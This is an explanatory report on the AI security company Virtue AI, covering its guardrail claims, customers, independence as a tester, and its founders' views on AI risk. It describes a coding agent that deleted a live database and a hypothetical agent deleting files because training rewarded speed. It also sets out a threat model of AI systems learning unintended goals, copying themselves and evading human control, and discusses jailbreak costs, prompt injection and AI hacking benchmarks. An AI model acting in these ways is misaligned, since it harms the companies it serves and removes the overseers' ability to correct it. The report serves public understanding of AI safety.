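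The category counts are a poor measure of how thorough the tests are. The usage guide lists "network intrusion" under both the AI Act and company policies, and it counts gore once for pictures and again for video. The figure of 1,000 categories, reported in Techzine's *Virtue AI builds red team dream team for agentic AI lifecyle*, could reflect many new tests or a finer division of the old ones. The advertised number of attack methods grew even faster, from over 100 strategies for agents in January 2026 to over 1,000 algorithms in March, but the company did not explain what it counts as an algorithm.

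The most specific figures for VirtueGuard come from its distributor Together AI, in *VirtueGuard* (2025). This is not an outside test, because Chris Ré, a co-founder of Together AI, is also an investor in Virtue AI. Together AI put VirtueGuard's response time at 8 milliseconds, against more than 400 for large cloud providers, and a claim of "50x faster" is based on this comparison. The 8-millisecond figure fits the delay of under 10 milliseconds that sellers advertise. It isn't clear whether both times include sending the text over the internet. If only the slower one does, the network could account for much of the gap.

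Together AI also compared the filters by F1, a score that combines *precision* (the share of flagged items that are really harmful) with *recall* (the share of harmful items that the filter flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

VirtueGuard scored 89 percent, Microsoft's Azure filter 81 and Amazon's Bedrock filter 76. VirtueGuard's score is therefore 10 percent higher than Azure's and 17 percent higher than Bedrock's, not 40 to 50 percent as the company claimed in April. The difference is larger when measured by how far each filter fell short of a perfect score. VirtueGuard fell short by 11 points, which is 42 percent less than Azure and 54 percent less than Bedrock. The company may have meant something like this, but it has not explained its figure.

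Without the test set, nobody outside Virtue AI can repeat the comparison or check whether it favoured VirtueGuard. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, worked with Nvidia on a test that outsiders can check. It ran a range of guardrails on three open datasets and reported their F1, speed, recall and treatment of safe content separately. Virtue AI cites no such open dataset for its advertised figures. Filters also tend to do worse against attackers who keep adapting until something gets through, so even a fair score on fixed examples would probably overstate the protection.

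The false positive rate may matter most to customers. If a large company's agents take a million harmless actions a day, a guardrail with a false positive rate of 1 percent would raise 10,000 false alarms daily. At one minute per alarm, reviewing them would take about 21 full-time employees. If there were also 100 real attacks a day and the guardrail caught 90, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, so reviewers would start dismissing alarms without looking.

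Together AI reported a false positive rate of 5.8 percent for VirtueGuard and 23.5 percent for Amazon's filter. At 5.8 percent, the same company would still get 58,000 false alarms a day. The actual rate could be much lower, because test sets often contain many borderline cases and ordinary office work contains few. Only a trial on the company's own traffic would show the actual rate.

### Who uses the products?

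The strongest public evidence that Virtue AI has a customer comes from the software company ServiceNow, because it published the information itself. ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian Model Card* lists VirtueGuard-Text-Lite, a text-only version of the filter, as part of a feature that detects prompt injection and offensive content. ServiceNow runs it alongside gpt-oss-120b, a much larger OpenAI model.

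Uber and Glean also made public statements, but these appeared in Virtue AI's own funding announcement. Kai Wang, a product manager at Uber, confirmed that the companies were working together on content filters for Uber's AI applications. Arvind Jain, Glean's chief executive, was less specific, crediting the collaboration with helping Glean "stay ahead of emerging threats". In January 2026, Andrew Chin of the investment firm AllianceBernstein used the same phrase in a very similar sentence, which suggests Virtue AI supplied a draft. These endorsements confirm that the customers exist but contain no measurements. Lightspeed has invested in both Glean and Virtue AI.

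The evidence that AI labs are customers is weaker and comes mainly from Virtue AI's own customer lists, which by March 2026 also named Anthropic. A listed customer might use a product every day or have paid for one short test. Gold reported in October that the company had previously worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and NIST, the US government's standards institute, but did not describe the work. A statement from any of the three describing that work would be much better evidence.

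### Can a supplier be an independent tester?

Virtue AI presents itself as an "authenticated third-party partner", and its March announcement describes ForgingGround as an independent layer of oversight. The company is independent in that it did not build the agent under test, but it depends on the agent's owner for money. It was also a supplier to Meta, which then hired a whole team from it.

This conflict matters little if the office only wants to know where its agent fails, since it paid for the test to find those failures. The conflict becomes serious when the office shows the report to a regulator or a buyer as proof of safety, because a tester known for harsh reports might lose clients. Virtue AI also has the opposite incentive, because it sells guardrails and gains when its tests make unprotected agents look dangerous.

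Publishing the prompts, as AIR-Bench does, can reduce the problem because anyone who suspects favouritism can run them again. Outsiders can't do this with a private VirtueRed report unless the customer releases the tests and the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the company's named customers, have the highest scores in the AIR-Bench table, which might look suspicious, but Google, another named customer, scored below Alibaba's Qwen3.

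Outside testers can also compare rival models on equal terms and name the ones that do worst. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July by the research group FAR.AI, estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to jailbreak. A company that hoped to sell to all four developers would have good commercial reasons not to publish that ranking.

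## What have the founders said about the risks of AI?

The founders have emphasised different risks. Song has given the gravest warnings, including that people could lose control of AI. She has also argued that AI will at first help hackers more than defenders. Li has talked mostly about what agents can do inside a company. Koyejo and Guestrin have written about the narrower questions of what a test of an AI system proves and when a person should trust a model's answer.

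### Li on agents as employees

Li made some of her remarks about risk while promoting Virtue AI. In April 2025, when the company announced its funding, she told Axios that AI's "very broad risk surface" raised many concerns, and that customers could focus on their products while Virtue AI supplied the security. In January 2026, Techzine's coverage of AgentSuite quoted her arguing that companies were already adopting agents, so what mattered was whether they could see and control what the agents did.

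Leiphone's July 2026 article gives a fuller account of Li's thinking, but it mostly paraphrases her and doesn't always separate her views from its own commentary. The view it most clearly attributes to her is that the main danger comes from AI models' abilities growing quickly while security tools, companies' procedures and industry standards lag behind, rather than from the models' strength alone.

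Agents make that lag more dangerous because they act on their mistakes. Leiphone cites a coding agent that deleted a live database. The article therefore compares an agent to a "digital employee". A company should decide what the agent may access when it starts work, supervise it, and withdraw its access when the work ends.

Li also thinks that alignment, or giving AI the right aims, is hard to separate from security once AI systems act. If a stranger's email gets an agent to send out a contract, the agent has failed at both. But an agent could also fail at alignment alone. It could resist every outside attack and still delete files it should have kept, because its training rewarded finishing tasks quickly.

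Li's company sold the remedy she recommends, but her argument doesn't depend on its products. Since the 1970s, security engineers have followed the principle of *least privilege*, giving each program only the access it needs. An agent that can't open the contracts can't leak them, whether or not the office has bought a guardrail. Li's reasoning therefore supports strict permissions more directly than buying a filter. Filters become useful when an agent needs risky access to do its job, such as when it has to both read contracts and write to clients.

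The employee comparison makes agents sound safer than they are. An employee knows that a stranger's email isn't an order from her boss, but an agent may miss the difference. She could also lose her job for leaking a contract, a threat that doesn't deter an agent. And one trick may work on thousands of copies of the same agent. Li could reply that companies should supervise agents more strictly than people.

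Song co-wrote a paper predicting that AI systems will eventually be able to get around the defences people build, which would make permissions and monitoring a temporary solution.

### Song on losing control

In 2023, Song signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (reproduced in *Taking control*, 2023). The heads of the three main AI companies also signed it. The statement gives no probability, explanation or policy, so Song's signature shows only that she took the danger seriously.

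*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) predicted that AI will outgrow human-made defences. It warned that AI systems better than people at many critical tasks might arrive within that decade or the next. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. Song put her name to the whole argument, though as one of 25 authors she did not necessarily write any particular sentence.

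They argued that people could lose control of AI systems, either unintentionally or by choice. Developers train AI systems with a reward signal, which usually fails to capture everything they want, and the training data never covers every situation, so a system may learn goals that nobody intended. If it is also good at hacking, persuasion and planning, it could copy itself to other computers, acquire money and allies, and become very hard to stop. People might also give up control voluntarily, because a company that pays staff to check its AI's decisions could lose to a competitor that doesn't. They also acknowledged that some of these failures had been shown only in theory or in laboratory experiments.

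They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety, and called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted governments to:

- require whistleblower protections, incident reports and registration of key facts about the most powerful systems;
- give outside auditors access to those systems' inner workings from the start of development;
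- make developers show that their plans keep risks acceptable, instead of waiting for a regulator to prove danger;
- hold developers liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented;
- prepare to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if necessary.

The strictest rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain levels of ability, and would relax if progress slowed.

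Song's second *Science* paper, "Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy" (July 2025), is more moderate. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford led it, and Koyejo was also an author. Song and her co-authors recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. They argued that policy should follow evidence and also help produce it. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a well-known critic of predictions of AI catastrophe, was another author, so the paper probably reflects what people with quite different fears could agree on. It doesn't show that Song had changed her mind.

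Narayanan's own view is the main challenge to the 2023 argument. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended treating AI as "normal technology", whose effects depend on how people and institutions gradually adopt it. He made an exception for a future break with the past, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself, and said people should take this possibility seriously. On his account, emergency powers would prepare for something that may never happen.

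Bengio and colleagues had already replied that preparing too early does far less harm than being unprepared, and that rules tied to AI's abilities would mostly stay inactive if progress were slow. Such rules depend on regulators noticing in time that AI has reached a dangerous level. Bengio and colleagues conceded that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, so they wanted large safety margins and put the burden of proof on developers.

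### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

In her November 2025 talk *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*, Song (2025) called hacking one of the biggest areas of AI risk. Her claims about hacking are easier to test than a forecast that people will lose control of AI.

She had set out the argument in April with several co-authors in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed how people were using AI at each stage of attack and defence. Criminals were already using it widely to deceive people through phishing, cloned voices and fake videos, but most AI attacks on software existed only in research. AI had helped defenders less, mainly by automating the detection of threats. She and her co-authors expected attackers to gain more in the short term, but thought that a coordinated effort could eventually give defenders the advantage.

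One reason is that an attacker needs a single flaw, while a defender has to fix all of them. Suppose a hospital's software has 20 unknown flaws, and an attacker with an AI tool has a 5 percent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

If the hospital fixes half the flaws, the attacker's chance falls only to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. These numbers are made up, and the calculation applies only if the remaining flaws are as easy to find as the ones the hospital fixed. If both sides use similar tools, the hospital will tend to fix the flaws that the attacker would have found, and the attacker's chance will fall much further.

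A second reason is that AI can help find a flaw in minutes, but somebody still has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine. Song said hospitals take 471 days on average to deploy fixes. Meanwhile, attackers can use the published fix to locate the flaw. The search has also become cheap, with leading models able to find previously unknown flaws for "a few dollars".

### What CyberGym measures

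Song's evidence for AI's growing hacking ability includes *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from her Berkeley group. It contains 1,507 flaws, all since repaired, that Google's automated testing service found in 188 open-source projects. In the main test, an agent receives the unrepaired code and a short description of one flaw, and must write an input that makes the program crash. It can try repeatedly and see the result each time. The input succeeds only if it crashes the unrepaired version and not the repaired one, which shows that the agent triggered the right flaw. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

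Scores rose very quickly:

| Model | Flaws reproduced |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, without extended reasoning (2025) | 17.9% |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning (2025) | 22.0% |
| Claude Mythos (April 2026) | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (2026) | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber (2026) | 86.2% |

The April 2026 score comes from *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a blog post by the security company depthfirst. The last two come from Google, as reported by the technology blog Build Fast with AI. The agents didn't all work under the same conditions. In her November 2025 talk, for example, Song said Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67 percent when it had more attempts. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but changes in conditions are unlikely to explain a rise from about 20 to over 80 percent.

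A high CyberGym score doesn't show whether attackers or defenders benefit, because an attacker can use a crash as the first step towards a break-in and a defender can use the same crash to confirm a flaw and check the repair. The main test also covers only memory-handling errors in C and C++ programs, and the agent gets a rough indication of where to look, so depthfirst wants the industry to move on to harder settings.

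Wang and colleagues also found 34 previously unknown flaws by letting agents search without a description and by checking crashes the agents had caused by accident.

Song's group has since built a broader benchmark, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), which uses 920 flaws from 139 projects to test whether agents can find a flaw, demonstrate it and repair it. Including repairs makes the benchmark more relevant to defenders. Song also leads a benchmark for the full sequence of a cyberattack, which received a three-year grant of $3.39 million in June 2025, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* (2025).

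The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that AI models with high hacking scores are safe, because serious attacks can take months to prepare or discover. Sceptics point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its release. The research organisation Epoch AI took up this objection in its 2026 review of Mythos.

The best evidence against Song's forecast comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave some large American technology firms early access to Mythos Preview. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared these firms with Chinese and Russian ones that had no access. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of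 disclosure fell by about two thirds. The number they exploited did not change, so the extra discoveries brought no visible increase or decrease in attacks.

Mosk's results weaken the claim that attackers must gain more at first. They also support Guo and colleagues' 2025 recommendation to give defenders access before everyone else. It's less clear what the results mean for a hospital, because large technology firms have staff who can repair software quickly, and a one-month window is too short to show what happens to organisations that install fixes a year later.

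### Song on agents and work

In June 2026, days before she joined Meta, Song told the *South China Morning Post* that the next frontier for AI was agents that do "economically valuable" work in many fields. "The goal is not to replace humans," she said (Chow, 2026, *Meta's new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*). She wanted agents to help people do their work better.

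Her group had just released a benchmark for such work, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), with 1,490 computer-based tasks from 55 fields. Professionals supplied projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. One task is to move a running cheetah from one video into footage of a different race, matching its movement and colours. The agent works on a remote computer with professional software installed, and a program usually checks the result against a hidden reference. The team keeps about 90 percent of the tasks private so that developers can't train their models on them.

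In the first results, the best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, fully completed 24 percent of the public tasks. Most agents completed none of the 38 hardest tasks, and no agent completed more than one. The researchers found that about three quarters of one Claude agent's failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach, which suggests that it lacked specialist knowledge.

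Agents have improved a lot since then. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a later leaderboard based on 122 public tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with 45.9 percent. The tasks have changed, so this result isn't exactly comparable to the earlier one. With partial credit, Gemini's average score was 77.4 percent. An agent that does most of a job but often fails to finish it still needs a person, which for now fits Song's description of agents as helpers.

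However, agents take the benchmark without human help, and the main score counts only tasks they finish completely, so progress on it means needing people less. Sun and colleagues acknowledged that agents might disrupt the labour market, particularly entry-level jobs held by graduates. Song was describing her aim, but employers will decide whether agents assist employees or replace them.

Other researchers doubt that such a test can predict economic change. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, argue that tests of single agents miss the effects of coordination between agents, which they consider decisive. Narayanan denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Sun and colleagues claimed, fairly cautiously, that if agents pass the exam, further progress "may begin to register" in the economy.

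### Koyejo and Guestrin on measurement and trust

Koyejo's work on risk is mostly about whether tests support the conclusions people draw from them. In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), Olawale Salaudeen, Koyejo and others argued that a good score on graduate exam questions shows that a model can answer such questions, but claiming that it can reason in general requires further evidence. By the same standard, a score of 86 percent on CyberGym is evidence that a model can reproduce memory flaws from a description, but much weaker evidence that it can break into a hospital's computer systems.

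This approach conflicts with part of the 2023 paper that Song signed, in which Bengio and colleagues warned that unforeseen abilities "appear spontaneously" as developers build larger systems. Koyejo argued in a paper that same year that some of these apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the tests. If he is right, better measurement could give earlier warning of a dangerous ability. But a government that waits for a fully validated test may act too late. The 2025 *Science* paper, which both founders signed, offers a partial answer, because governments can require companies to disclose information while researchers improve the tests.

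Guestrin's 2016 work on LIME is about trust in individual predictions and addresses ordinary mistakes by models. It is little evidence of his views on extinction, hackers or regulation.

### Accidents and regulation

Li and Song both worry about accidents as well as deliberate misuse, but the accidents they describe differ greatly in scale. Li's examples are a deleted database and a leaked file, which a company can investigate and often repair. According to the 2023 paper, unintended behaviour could become irreversible once a system is capable enough. These views are compatible, since an agent that exceeds its permissions today could be an early, minor form of the problem Song fears.

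They differ more on who should do the checking. Leiphone reports that Li thinks a company's own red team should work throughout development, with outsiders bringing a fresh view before important releases. In this account, companies should also turn their principles into measurable, auditable procedures, because researchers, lawyers, customers and regulators disagree about how much risk is acceptable. A company could do all of this voluntarily and choose its own testers, as Virtue AI's customers did. But under the rules that Song and her co-authors proposed in 2023, developers of the most powerful systems would have to admit outside auditors.
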